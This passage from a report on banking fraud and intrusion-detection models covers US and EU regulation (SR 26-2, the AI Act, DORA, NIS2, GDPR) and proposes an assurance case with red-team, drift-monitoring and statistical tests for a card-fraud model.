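Something similar happened in November 2025 at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites. Cloudflare uses a machine learning model to score every request, and its customers use the scores to decide which bots to let in. The model needs a file that lists its features. The chief executive, quoted in Willison (2025), explained that a change to a database's permissions produced multiple entries in this file and doubled its size. Cloudflare sent the file to all its machines, where it exceeded a size limit and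 made the software fail. According to Stas in Ops (2025), a personal summary of the company's account, an older version of the software kept running but gave every request a score of 0. If a bank's fraud system gave every payment a score of 0 and a low score meant "safe", the bank would approve every payment the model should have stopped.

The analogy is weaker for missed fraud, which isn't obvious within minutes the way a crash is. If the bank tries a new model on 1% of its payments for a day, the trial covers 10,000 payments, with about 17 frauds at the 0.17% rate in the public card data. A model that catches 70% of them will miss about five, while one that catches 90% will miss about two. That difference could easily be chance, and the bank may not learn of it for weeks, because customers report fraud late. A short staged release can therefore catch broken software and a large rise in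 false declines, but it is a poor test of whether the model still catches fraud. To test that, the bank needs a longer trial or a period of running the new model alongside the live one without affecting payments.

Fraudsters can also exploit the trial. A thief with many stolen cards could notice that some get approved more often and concentrate on those, whereas no one directs a software bug at the computers with the weakest protection.

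Rollback is easier for a bank because its model usually runs on central servers that stay on, so staff can restore the old version without repairing millions of computers. But drift may have made the old model less accurate since the bank trained it, whereas CrowdStrike could return to a file that had worked the day before.

The bank may have no control over the release if a vendor runs the model. A bank that validates a vendor's model should also find out how the vendor releases changes and whether the bank can delay or reverse them.

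## What US bank guidance and EU law require of these models

US banks have had federal guidance since 2011 on checking the models they use, including those bought from vendors. In April 2026 federal regulators replaced it with a shorter version and stated that examiners would not criticise a bank for departing from the new guidance. The EU's AI Act puts strict duties on high-risk systems, which do not include fraud detectors or most intrusion detectors. Banks and infrastructure operators in the EU still have duties under cybersecurity and data protection laws.

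### What the US agencies expect of a bought-in fraud score

The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the federal agencies that supervise banks, jointly issued the new guidance on model risk management. This is a bank's process for validating, approving and monitoring its models. The Federal Reserve's version is SR 26-2. According to its cover letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the guidance replaces SR 11-7, issued in 2011, and a 2021 statement on the models banks use to detect money laundering.

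The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. A boosted-tree model that produces fraud scores fits that definition. But the guidance never mentions fraud, so a bank has to work out how the principles apply to fraud scores.

Suppose a bank with $80 billion in assets buys a score from a vendor and declines every card payment that scores over 0.9.

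The bank first has to decide how much checking the score needs, which depends on the score's materiality. Materiality combines exposure (how much the bank's decisions depend on the model) with purpose. If the bank handles a million payments a day averaging $60, the score affects $60 million a day. The agencies also treat models that manage financial risk as riskier than most. The score is therefore among the bank's most material models, while a model that predicts call volume to the fraud helpline might need little more than an entry in the bank's inventory.

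The Federal Reserve and the other agencies now define model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". The definition in the earlier guidance, SR 11-7, covered adverse consequences in general, including damage to a bank's reputation. Under the new wording, an honest customer's failed payment seems to matter only if it costs the bank money.

The agencies also expect "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by experts who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective and have the standing to get it changed. The vendor's engineers are not independent. The bank's fraud team may not be either, since its managers answer for fraud losses and may tolerate a model that declines too many honest customers. A data scientist from another department could provide effective challenge, but only if the bank would postpone a launch on her advice.

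### Validating the score

A bank normally validates a model before first using it. If fraud is rising fast and the bank can't wait, the agencies accept earlier use with extra controls. For example, the bank could use the score to send payments to review but not to decline them.

Validation includes assessing conceptual soundness, which covers the model's design, assumptions and data, and the tests its developers ran. The bank could ask how the vendor found out which past payments were fraudulent, how long it waited for disputes, and how it handled declined payments. If the vendor trained the model on payments to large online shops and the bank's customers mostly buy petrol and groceries, the score may rank their payments poorly.

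For models that are hard to assess on theoretical grounds, the agencies suggest measures of interpretability or a comparison with another model. For the comparison, the bank could train a simple boosted-tree model on its own payments and check whether the vendor's score detects more fraud for the same number of alerts.

Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened. This is harder for a fraud score than for most bank models, because declined payments have no known outcome. Suppose a bank declines 3,000 payments in a month and later learns of 400 frauds among those it approved. Its records don't show how many of the declined payments were fraudulent. If 90% were, the score caught 2,700 of 3,100 frauds, a recall of 87%. If only 30% were, it caught 900 of 1,300, a recall of 69%.

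Before switching to the score, a bank can narrow this range by having the vendor score last year's payments, when the score had no influence on decisions, and comparing the results with the disputes that followed. The outcomes of payments that the bank's old system blocked will still be missing. The agencies mention data limitations as a reason for methods to vary, but they give no advice on outcomes that are unknown because the model blocked the payments.

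Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still works as products, clients and market conditions change. The bank can see a jump in declines the same day, but missed fraud takes weeks to show up. If performance falls, the bank may apply an overlay, an adjustment to the model's output. For example, the bank could send every payment over $500 from a new device to review until the vendor retrains the model.

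### When the vendor won't open the box

The Federal Reserve and its partner agencies expect a bank to validate a vendor's product, or have an outside party do so, even if the vendor refuses to share its code, training data or method. The bank should understand the model's design, the data behind it and its performance, and should keep comparing the model's scores with outcomes. It should also document and justify any changes it makes to the product.

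The list is sensible, but it gives the bank no power over the vendor. A small bank that buys from a large payment processor may get only a brochure and a table of results on the vendor's own data. The bank can still test the model from outside by running old payments through it. This would reveal weak performance on the bank's own customers, but almost certainly not a backdoor.

The bank also needs to know when the model changes, because the agencies tie the timing of validation to the frequency and scope of changes. If a vendor retrains its model every week, the version in use is not the one the bank validated last year. A bank could ask in its contract for notice of each new version and time to run it alongside the old one.

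The agencies expect a bank to look at risk across its own models, for instance when several rely on the same data, but not across models at different banks. If 40 banks buy the same fraud score from a vendor that trains its model on labels from all of them, a false label from one bank could affect decisions at the other 39. A validation team at any one bank would be poorly placed to detect this.

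### No mention of attackers

SR 26-2 doesn't call for adversarial testing. The agencies name two performance tests. An out-of-sample test uses records the model didn't train on, and an out-of-time test uses records from a later period, which helps to detect drift. Neither test shows whether a thief could get a declined payment through by lowering the amount or using another phone. The guidance lists changes that banks should monitor, such as those in markets and clients, but the list doesn't include opponents who study the model.

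SR 11-7 didn't call for adversarial testing either, but it came slightly closer. Under it, developers were supposed to show that a model was robust and stable and to evaluate its behaviour over a range of input values, and the new text has no equivalent.

A careful bank could still infer from the principles that it should attack its own fraud model as a test, or pay someone to do so. The agencies want experts to question a model's assumptions, and every fraud model assumes that fraudsters will keep behaving roughly as they did in the training data. But a bank that tested its model only on last quarter's payments could fairly claim to have done the tests the agencies name.

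### What the guidance leaves out

The guidance covers non-generative machine learning and excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". It also excludes deterministic rules with no statistical theory behind them. The guidance therefore covers only part of an ordinary fraud system. It applies to the boosted trees, but not to an AI agent that investigates the alerts or to a handwritten rule that blocks all payments to a certain country, even though that rule may decline more honest customers than the model does.

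Whether the guidance covers tabular foundation models is less clear, because the agencies don't define generative AI. TabPFN is a transformer, like large language models, but it returns a probability of fraud rather than text, so the guidance probably covers it. A learned intrusion detector at a bank also seems to fit the definition of a model, though a detector that only matches signatures doesn't.

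The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though a smaller bank may need it too if it relies heavily on complex models. Small banks probably buy more of their fraud models than they build, so the advice on vendors may be most useful to them.

Other supervisors partly fill this gap. In *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, Pape (2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks and that their umbrella group has published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use.

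In November 2026 the OCC (2026) published a framework for examining banks' use of what it calls "super intelligence". The framework lists fraud detection among those uses and has separate parts on testing, cybersecurity and vendors. According to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, it creates no new requirements. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) adds that the OCC considers it more applicable to generative AI and agents, and leaves other models to the April guidance. Examiners reviewing an ordinary fraud score will therefore mostly use the April guidance, which doesn't mention attackers.

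The OCC framework may matter more for network security, where banks have begun to use AI agents. According to a Reuters report in the Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), the three federal agencies were asking banks whether they used AI agents in cyber defence, what limits they set and how they could shut the agents down.

### Guidance that examiners can't enforce

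The agencies state that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for not following the guidance. In a footnote, they add that they may still act against violations of law, or against "unsafe or unsound practices" that stem from poor management of model risk.

Suppose an examiner finds that the bank in the example has never compared its fraud score with real outcomes. She can't object merely because the bank has departed from SR 26-2. She would have to argue that the neglect is itself unsafe or unsound, which is hard to do before the bank has lost much money.

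The law firm Davis Polk sets out the case for this approach. Examiners had long treated the 2011 guidance as if it were law, and many people in banking found it too prescriptive yet unclear in important places. The agencies wanted to cut unnecessary burden and let examiners concentrate on larger risks. The OCC had already begun reducing that burden in a 2025 bulletin, cited in its *Model Risk Management* (2026), which told community banks that they did not have to validate every model each year.

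The argument is somewhat persuasive for fraud models. If a bank needs three months to approve each new version, its model is always at least three months behind fraudsters' current methods, and a team that expects a long review may put off retraining. Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, also argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools to make sure banks' AI systems operate safely.

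American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that bankers have to resolve many concerns about AI, especially agents, for themselves. In April the agencies promised to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future", partly conceding the point. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports a broader complaint from Senator Elizabeth Warren, who urged the three agencies to reverse policies that curb examiners' enforcement powers because she thinks the policies leave banks more exposed to cyber threats. The article doesn't name SR 26-2 as one of those policies.

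Evidence that would settle whether voluntary guidance works is hard to find, such as a comparison of how often models failed at banks under strict and light supervision. A bank's incentives are perhaps a better guide. A bank that bears fraud losses itself has good reason to check its fraud score even if examiners cannot require it. It has less reason when the losses fall on customers, as most losses from fraudulent credit transfers in Europe do, and less still when its model wrongly turns away honest people. Voluntary guidance is least likely to work in these last two cases.

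### The AI Act's exception for fraud detection

The EU's AI Act applies most of its requirements to high-risk systems. One way a system can qualify as high-risk is by having a use listed in Annex III. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, use suitable data, keep records and allow for human oversight. Article 15 also requires them to take appropriate measures against attacks, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err.

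Point 5(b) of the annex covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, except those used to detect financial fraud. A model that scores card payments would be outside point 5(b) even without the exception, because it doesn't assess whether anyone can repay a loan. The exception matters mainly for loan applications, where a lender checks for forged payslips and stolen identities while deciding whether to lend.

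The Act's high-risk boundary can look odd from a technical point of view. FraudBench tests the same attack on a loan-default model and on payment-fraud models. If a European lender used the loan-default model to decide on ordinary consumer loans, the model would be high-risk, and Article 15 would require protection against such attacks. The Act has no such requirement for the payment-fraud models, although they are the ones professional criminals target every day.

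### Systems with more than one purpose

In its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026), the European Commission interprets the exception as applying only if fraud detection is the system's main intended use. The Commission gives pattern recognition and anomaly detection as typical signs of a fraud detection system, in contrast to assessing a person's "ability or willingness to repay a loan".

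Fraud detection can overlap with credit risk assessment. Someone who borrows money without intending to repay it commits fraud and is also a bad credit risk. A lender might train a model to predict which borrowers will miss their first payment, because many of them never meant to pay. The model's single score would then reflect both fraud risk and credit risk.

The table gives the draft's position on several kinds of system. The last column is partly an interpretation, because the Commission doesn't discuss all of these examples.

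| System | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Score for card payments | No, because Annex III doesn't list this use |
| Detector of forged documents in loan applications | No |
| The same detector, with its output also used in the credit assessment | No for the detector alone, but perhaps yes for the combination |
| One model that assesses creditworthiness and also flags fraud | Yes, unless fraud detection is the main purpose |
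| Monitoring for money laundering | No, unless it is linked to a credit assessment and meant for that as well |
| Life or health insurance pricing with a fraud feature | Yes, though a fraud detector that is a separate system stays outside |

The third row is the most difficult. The Commission writes that a fraud detector stays outside point 5(b) even if a lender uses its output to assess creditworthiness. But earlier in the draft, it treats several AI systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person, so that nobody can avoid the rules by splitting a system into pieces. Suppose a lender feeds a fraud score into its credit model, which then refuses the loan. The credit model is high-risk on any reading. It is unclear whether the fraud detector becomes part of the high-risk system, and this determines whether its vendor has to meet the Act's requirements.

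Adding a human reviewer wouldn't take the lender's model out of the high-risk class, because the Commission considers a system's purpose, not who takes the final decision. The Act exempts systems that perform only a narrow or preparatory task, but the Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that this exemption never applies to systems that profile people, as credit models do. The article also notes that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of use won't keep a product out of the high-risk class if the provider's marketing promotes them.

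### Cybersecurity components and safety components

Intrusion detectors have a separate exception. Point 2 of Annex III covers AI systems used as safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Recital 55, part of the Act's introductory text, excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. Point 2 doesn't list banking, so an intrusion detector on a bank's own network doesn't need this exception.

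In the draft guidelines, the European Commission describes a safety component as one that directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure, for example by stopping a machine when it behaves dangerously. A fire-alarm controller in a cloud data centre qualifies, but a honeypot (a decoy that lures attackers) or a tool that helps detect unauthorised access does not. The rule also applies only if a member state has formally identified the operator as critical.

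The word "solely" leaves room for doubt about systems that monitor industrial equipment. A detector at a waterworks, for example, might learn the normal pattern of commands to the pumps and stop a pump when the pattern looks wrong. It would do so whether a hacker or a broken sensor sent the abnormal command, because it can't distinguish the two. This detector would probably be a safety component because it physically protects the equipment. A detector that reads the same network's flow records and only alerts an analyst would probably not be, even if it were the operator's only chance of noticing the hacker in time.

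### A draft and a later date

In the part of the draft on general principles (2026), the Commission says that its guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. The consultation on the draft closed in July 2026, and the Legal 500 article reports that no final version existed on 20 November. *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), a newsletter from EU AI Regulation Decoded, gives the end of 2026 as the planned date for the final version.

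Lenders have until 2 December 2027 to meet the duties for Annex III systems. The original deadline was August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed it. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, gives missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. The standards bodies had missed two deadlines, and by October only one standard, on quality management, was ready. More than 110 EU companies had also supported a two-year pause, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*.

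The high-risk rules apply to a system that is on the market before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A lender that launches a combined credit and fraud model in November 2027 could therefore be exempt for years. Monthly retraining on new data probably wouldn't count as a design change, but replacing boosted trees with a neural network might.

### DORA and NIS2

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, payment firms and most other financial companies in the EU since January 2025. It covers their computer systems in general, including fraud-scoring systems, whether or not the AI Act also applies. A bank must identify the systems its important services depend on, test them at least once a year, report major incidents and keep a register of its technology suppliers. If a supplier supports an important function, the contract must give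 the bank the right to inspect the supplier and a way to leave.

This gives a European bank more leverage in negotiating with a vendor than SR 26-2 gives an American one. But DORA deals with system failures and break-ins, and contains little about models that are wrong. The bank may have to report an incident if the vendor's server goes down and payments can't be scored for three hours, but it may have nothing to report if drift slowly lowers the score's recall from 90% to 70% while every server keeps running.

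DORA's most demanding tests are probably more useful for intrusion detectors. Supervisors select certain larger institutions, which must undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years. Testers imitate the methods of real attackers against live systems, usually without the bank's defenders knowing beforehand. The tests avoid several weaknesses of public datasets, because the traffic is the bank's own and the testers adapt when something blocks them. But one exercise covers only a few attack paths, so it can't give a reliable detection rate. DORA allows testers to attack the fraud model too, but doesn't clearly require it.

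The NIS2 directive sets similar duties for medium and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure. Banks mostly follow DORA, which takes precedence for them. Under NIS2, an organisation must manage security risks, including those from its suppliers, and have procedures for assessing whether its measures work. It must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, then submit a fuller account within 72 hours and a final report within a month.

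NIS2 neither requires a hospital to use machine learning nor sets an acceptable false-alarm rate. Still, a hospital that relies on a learned detector would struggle to defend its procedures if its only evidence were the supplier's score on CIC-IDS2017. The details of these duties vary by country because each member state has to put the directive into national law.

### Automated decisions and the SCHUFA judgment

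Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises the decision. In the first two cases, the company must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result. A law that authorises such decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards.

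In December 2023, the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. When she asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA gave her only general information and argued that the lender had made the decision. Firms that only supplied scores had been able to argue this for years. The court reasoned that accepting the argument would leave a gap, because the lender can't explain a calculation it has never seen and the agency wouldn't have to explain it.

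The same reasoning could apply to a fraud-detection vendor. If a bank closes every account that scores over 0.9, it draws strongly on the score, and the vendor may be making the decision. Having an analyst approve each closure without investigating would hardly change this. But the judgment concerned credit scores, and the court has not said that it extends to fraud.

Whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies depends largely on how the decision affects the customer. Declining a €240 headphones order probably doesn't have a significant enough effect, because the customer can use another card, but closing an account or refusing to open one probably does. Banks can also point to Recital 71, which gives fraud monitoring as an example of something the law may authorise. That helps only where a law actually authorises the decision and protects the customer's interests.

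Explaining decisions is harder for fraud models than for most others because the explanation can help fraudsters. An honest applicant who was rejected because her address didn't match an old record needs to know the reason so that she can correct the mismatch, but the same explanation shows a fraudster which field to falsify more carefully next time. In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, the Court of Justice ruled that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles behind such a decision, but not necessarily to the algorithm. A bank could explain the mismatched address without revealing how much weight the model gives each feature.

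These rules may change too. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states, has agreed its position on simplifying EU rules on data protection, privacy and cyber incident reporting.

### Are the exceptions justified?

The European Commission says the short list in Annex III avoids unnecessary burdens on the many systems that pose less risk. For fraud detection, the Act's Recital 58 refers to systems that EU law provides for, and EU payment law requires banks to monitor payments for fraud. It would be inconsistent for EU law to require these systems and also make them hard to operate. The Commission also notes that other EU laws already govern efforts to combat money laundering.

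Speed is another possible reason, though a weaker one than it seems. Fraud models need frequent updates, and delaying each update for a formal assessment would help fraudsters. But under the AI Act, a provider can describe planned changes in its first assessment, and those changes then don't require a new one. Nightly retraining by a fixed method could be handled this way.

The strongest objection is that false alarms harm people. Jesus and colleagues found that fraud models for bank-account applications can wrongly flag older applicants far more often than younger ones. The Commission's draft lists a bank account as an essential private service. A model that refused people an account because of their credit scores would be high-risk, but one that refuses them on suspicion of fraud isn't, even though both leave the applicant without an account. Article 22 lets rejected applicants contest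 the decision, but it doesn't require anyone to test the model for age differences in false alarms before using it.

The exception for cybersecurity has a similar problem. An intruder who reaches the controls of a waterworks can cause physical harm, so a detector meant to catch intruders protects people's safety, though less directly than a valve does. NIS2 makes the operator responsible for its defences, which is reasonable if operators can judge the detectors they buy. Many probably can't, because a supplier's test scores are a poor guide to performance on another network. Requiring suppliers to publish more useful tests would help operators.

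The exception seems easier to defend for card payments than for account applications. Card payments are small, the customer can usually pay another way, and the bank loses business if it declines too many honest people. But when a bank refuses a doubtful applicant for an account, it loses little and may never find out that the applicant was honest.

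## An assurance case for a fraud model and an intrusion detector

Neither the US guidance nor the EU rules explain how a bank should decide from test results whether to rely on a model. Engineers in safety-critical industries do this with an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York describe how to write one for a machine learning model. They had driverless cars and medical diagnosis in mind, so a bank would have to adapt the method.

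### How AMLAS works

AMLAS has six stages, which run alongside the development of the model. For a fraud model, they would look roughly like this:

1. Scoping. The bank works out how the model's mistakes could cause harm, and what the model must therefore achieve. If fixed rules or human reviewers catch some of the mistakes, the model can have an easier target.
2. Requirements. Data scientists turn these aims into numbers they can test. At least one must concern performance and one robustness, meaning how well the model copes with inputs that differ somewhat from its training data.
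3. Data. The team collects separate data for training, for its own tests and for final verification. It checks whether each set is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. Learning. The team trains several models, picks one and logs its reasons.
5. Verification. People who did not build the model test it on data that the developers have never seen.
6. Deployment. Engineers connect the model to the live system, test the two together, and plan how to monitor the model and what to do when it fails.

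After a failure at one stage, the team may have to return to an earlier one. Each stage also adds to the argument, always with a claim, the evidence for it, and an explanation of why that evidence supports it. The team records its assumptions next to the claims that depend on them. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to an emergency brake for cars, reports 34 items of evidence from the whole process.

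*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a car that must obey stop signs. It derives three requirements for the sign-detection software. The software must find any stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of video frames, report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames, and place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. The paper then converts these requirements into one target for the model, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. The assurance case needs an argument that a model reaching this target also meets the three requirements, and test results as evidence that the model reaches it.

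The translation is the weak point, because a model could reach 0.90 and still report too many false signs. Paterson and colleagues write that a single threshold is rarely enough. Mean average precision is closely related to PR-AUC, so a bank that required only a certain PR-AUC would have the same problem.

### What changes when the harm is financial and the opponent adapts

AMLAS includes security requirements only where they affect safety, so a bank has to start from a different list of harms. Hawkins and colleagues suggest basing limits on the existing system, standards and stakeholders' views. A bank could start with its current fraud losses, but these leave out honest customers whose payments fail and any losses that customers bear themselves, so the assurance case needs a separate limit for each.

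The opponent matters more. In the stop-sign example, robustness means coping with rain, fog, glare, poor light, obstructions and damaged signs. Paterson and colleagues list ranges for these conditions that give 1,728 combinations. Testers can sample these because nobody chooses the weather to make the model fail. A fraudster, however, looks for the combination that the model handles worst and reuses it. *Adversarial Machine Learning: Bayesian Perspectives* (2020) notes that machine learning usually assumes that cases are independent and come from one fixed distribution, an assumption that people undermine when they alter data for gain.

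Hawkins and colleagues mention adversarial behaviour only briefly, as one source of faulty inputs. A bank's assurance case therefore needs a separate claim about evasion. It also needs an expiry date, because evidence about last year's fraudsters becomes less useful even if the model is unchanged. *E-LENS* (2025), which applies assurance cases to AI ethics, also stresses that developers must keep updating a case as data and performance change.

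Frequent retraining is also awkward, because AMLAS requires the deployment stage for every update. A model retrained every night would need it 365 times a year. A bank could instead write the case about the retraining procedure, and have software test each new version and block any that fails. This wouldn't work for a tabular foundation model with a live context, where a new row can change predictions without any update to test. AMLAS mainly covers models trained on a fixed set of labelled data. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) extends it to models that learn by trial and error, and live contexts would probably need an extension too.

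### A case for a card-fraud model

A hypothetical bank handles a million online card payments a day, of which 1,000 are attempted frauds averaging €80. The bank decides it can tolerate €24,000 of missed fraud a day, so the model has to catch 70% of the €80,000 of attempted fraud. It also accepts about 2,000 false alerts a day, or 0.2% of honest payments. Most alerts lead to a prompt in the customer's app, and analysts look at the largest payments.

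The top claim is that, for the next six months, the model is acceptable for scoring online card payments by existing personal customers. It doesn't cover bank transfers or business cards. Six narrower claims support it. The pass marks are illustrative, and a real bank would have to derive its own from its losses.

| Claim | Test | Pass mark | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model catches enough fraud at a false-positive rate of 0.2% | Score two months of payments that the developers haven't seen, once the time for disputes is over | Recall of at least 70% by number and by value, after allowing for sampling error | Head of model validation |
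| It keeps working on later data | Fix the model and threshold, then score each of the next three months | Recall of at least 65% and a false-positive rate of at most 0.3% in every month | Head of fraud analytics |
| It resists feasible evasion | Testers alter 300 frauds that the model catches, using only changes a thief could make, and try purchases with test cards | At most 10% of the altered frauds, and of the test purchases, get through at a profit to the thief | Head of the red team |
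| Its labels are trustworthy | Investigators recheck 300 fraud labels and 300 undisputed payments with high scores; testers try to change labels without approval | At most 2% of either sample is wrong, and no unapproved change succeeds | Head of fraud operations |
| The bank can release new versions safely | Run the new version beside the live one for four weeks, then use it on 1% of payments; practise reversing the release | Live scores match offline ones, false positives stay under 0.3%, and staff restore the old version in ten minutes | Release manager |
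| The fallback works | Cut the model off, slow it down, and make it give every payment the same score | Simple rules take over within a minute and catch at least 40% of fraud | Head of payment operations |

The owner is responsible for the evidence and has to tell the bank when a claim stops being true. Owners shouldn't review their own work, though. The fraud analytics team may run the monthly test, but the validation team should check it.

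The allowance for sampling error depends on how many frauds are in the test. Two months contain about 60,000, so an observed recall of 70.4% is enough to be 95% confident that the true figure is at least 70%. In a subgroup with 100 frauds, the model would have to catch 79 to meet the same target with the same confidence. Subgroups need checking because an overall average can hide poor results for some customers. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a kidney-failure model trained on data from patients who were 93.6% male. The bank could, for instance, apply its false-positive limit separately to each age group.

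### Noticing change before the labels arrive

Recall on later data takes weeks to measure, so the bank also watches whether the scores themselves are shifting. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which Baviskar (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, includes in a set of tests for financial models. The bank sorts payments into bins by score and compares each bin's share now ("actual") with its share at launch ("expected"):

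PSI = Σ (actual − expected) × ln(actual / expected)

If 50% of payments had low scores at launch, 30% medium and 20% high, and the shares are now 40%, 30% and 30%, the calculation is:

| Score | Expected | Actual | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 × ln(0.80) = 0.022 |
| Medium | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| High | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 × ln(1.50) = 0.041 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.063 |

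A fall in one bin can't cancel a rise in another, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. In this example, the number of payments with high scores rises by 50%, and the review workload would rise by the same proportion if each needed a review. A popular rule of thumb would still treat the scores as stable, because the index is below 0.1. The bank would do better to set the alarm from its own history, for example at a level that the weekly index passed only twice last year.

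PSI is also nearly useless for detecting missed fraud. Suppose 1% of payments normally score above the alert threshold, and a tenth of those are frauds. If all of these frauds started to score below it, the share above the threshold would fall from 1% to 0.9%, and PSI would be about 0.0001. The model would be catching no fraud, but a chart of PSI would look flat. PSI is good for detecting broken data feeds and changes in how honest customers shop.

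Baviskar suggests another early warning. When he attacked a credit model, the explanations for its scores often changed before its AUC fell. This might help, but the attacker in his experiment had full access to the model. In the simulated card payments described earlier, ordinary monthly retraining also changed the explanations, so this warning might often be a false alarm.

<br>

### What 300 clean trials show

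Some of the tests look for failures that should almost never happen, such as the backup rules not taking over. If the bank simulates *n* breakdowns and the rules take over every time, the failure rate is probably low, but it need not be zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

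(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. So 300 trials without a failure support a failure rate below 1%. The trials have to cover different breakdowns, at different times and under different loads, because repeating one breakdown 300 times shows little more than testing it once.

The label test in the table doesn't use a random sample of undisputed payments because the sample would have to be very large. Only one payment in 1,000 at this bank is a fraud, so if one undisputed payment in 10,000 were a hidden fraud, the training data would contain about one hidden fraud for every ten known ones. By the same formula, investigators would have to check 30,000 random undisputed payments and find no fraud to rule that out. Checking 300 payments with high scores is feasible and more likely to find hidden frauds,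 although it will miss those that the model gives low scores.

The 3/*n* bound assumes trials drawn at random from the conditions of use, so it fails once an attacker finds a disguise that works and repeats it. Suppose 0.5% of the ways to disguise a stolen-card payment get past the model. A tester who tries 300 at random has a 22% chance of finding none of them, and would then report a miss rate below 1%. A thief who tries 200 has a 63% chance of finding at least one. He then uses it for every later payment, and the model's miss rate on his payments stays close to 100% until the bank notices.

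### Red-team testing

A red team is a group that attacks a system on its owner's behalf. If the team finds no weakness, the bank knows only that these people didn't find one with the time and knowledge they had. That result is useful, but the bank can't convert it into a miss rate. The case should therefore state the test conditions, such as ten working days, 50 test cards and no information except whether each payment went through. A second round could give the team a copy of the model, because a real attacker might get one from a former employee or a hacked vendor.

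The case should also list the fields that the testers could change and the rules that altered records had to satisfy, since these choices greatly affected the results of Zeng and colleagues. Purchases with test cards, at shops that have agreed to take part, can show whether a person can produce the right device, location and timing together, and at what cost, which altered records can't show.

If the red team gives the developers all 30 payments that got through, they can add them to the training data, and the model will catch those payments without getting better at catching similar ones. Hawkins and colleagues want verification data hidden from developers for this reason. The red team could instead hand over half the payments with a description of the weakness, and keep the rest, along with some new variants, for the retest.

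The bank can choose which attacks to try using the taxonomy in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, published by NIST, the US standards institute. According to the OECD's summary, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), the taxonomy covers types of learning method, the stage at which an attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. One combination is a thief who wants a payment approved, can change the amount and the phone, and sees only "approved" or "declined". Another is an employee who edits labels before training and knows how the model works. For each plausible combination, the bank would record either a test or a reason for not testing.

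This exercise shows that none of the six claims covers a person who uses the model's answers to learn about customers. NIST's page for the report lists privacy breaches among its keywords, next to evasion and poisoning. The bank could add a seventh claim or state that the case leaves privacy out. A taxonomy only lists attacks, so the bank still has to judge how likely each one is and what counts as a pass.

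Few organisations seem to have been doing this in 2020. *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020) interviewed 28 organisations and found that practitioners lacked the means to protect their models, detect attacks or respond to them. The interviews are too old to be strong evidence about banks today.

### Running the new model beside the live one

Hawkins and colleagues recommend a shadow deployment, in which the new model scores real payments but the bank keeps acting on the old model's scores. The bank can then see how the new model behaves on live data before a staged release, without customers noticing any change.

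Repeating a model's tests on the system where it will run is a good way to find technical faults. In the stop-sign example, the car's computer needs lighter software that stores the model's numbers less precisely, so Paterson and colleagues rerun the verification tests on that computer. Similarly, a bank's live system might calculate a customer's average spending over 90 days when the training data used three calendar months. Comparing live and offline scores for the same payments would reveal the mismatch within hours.

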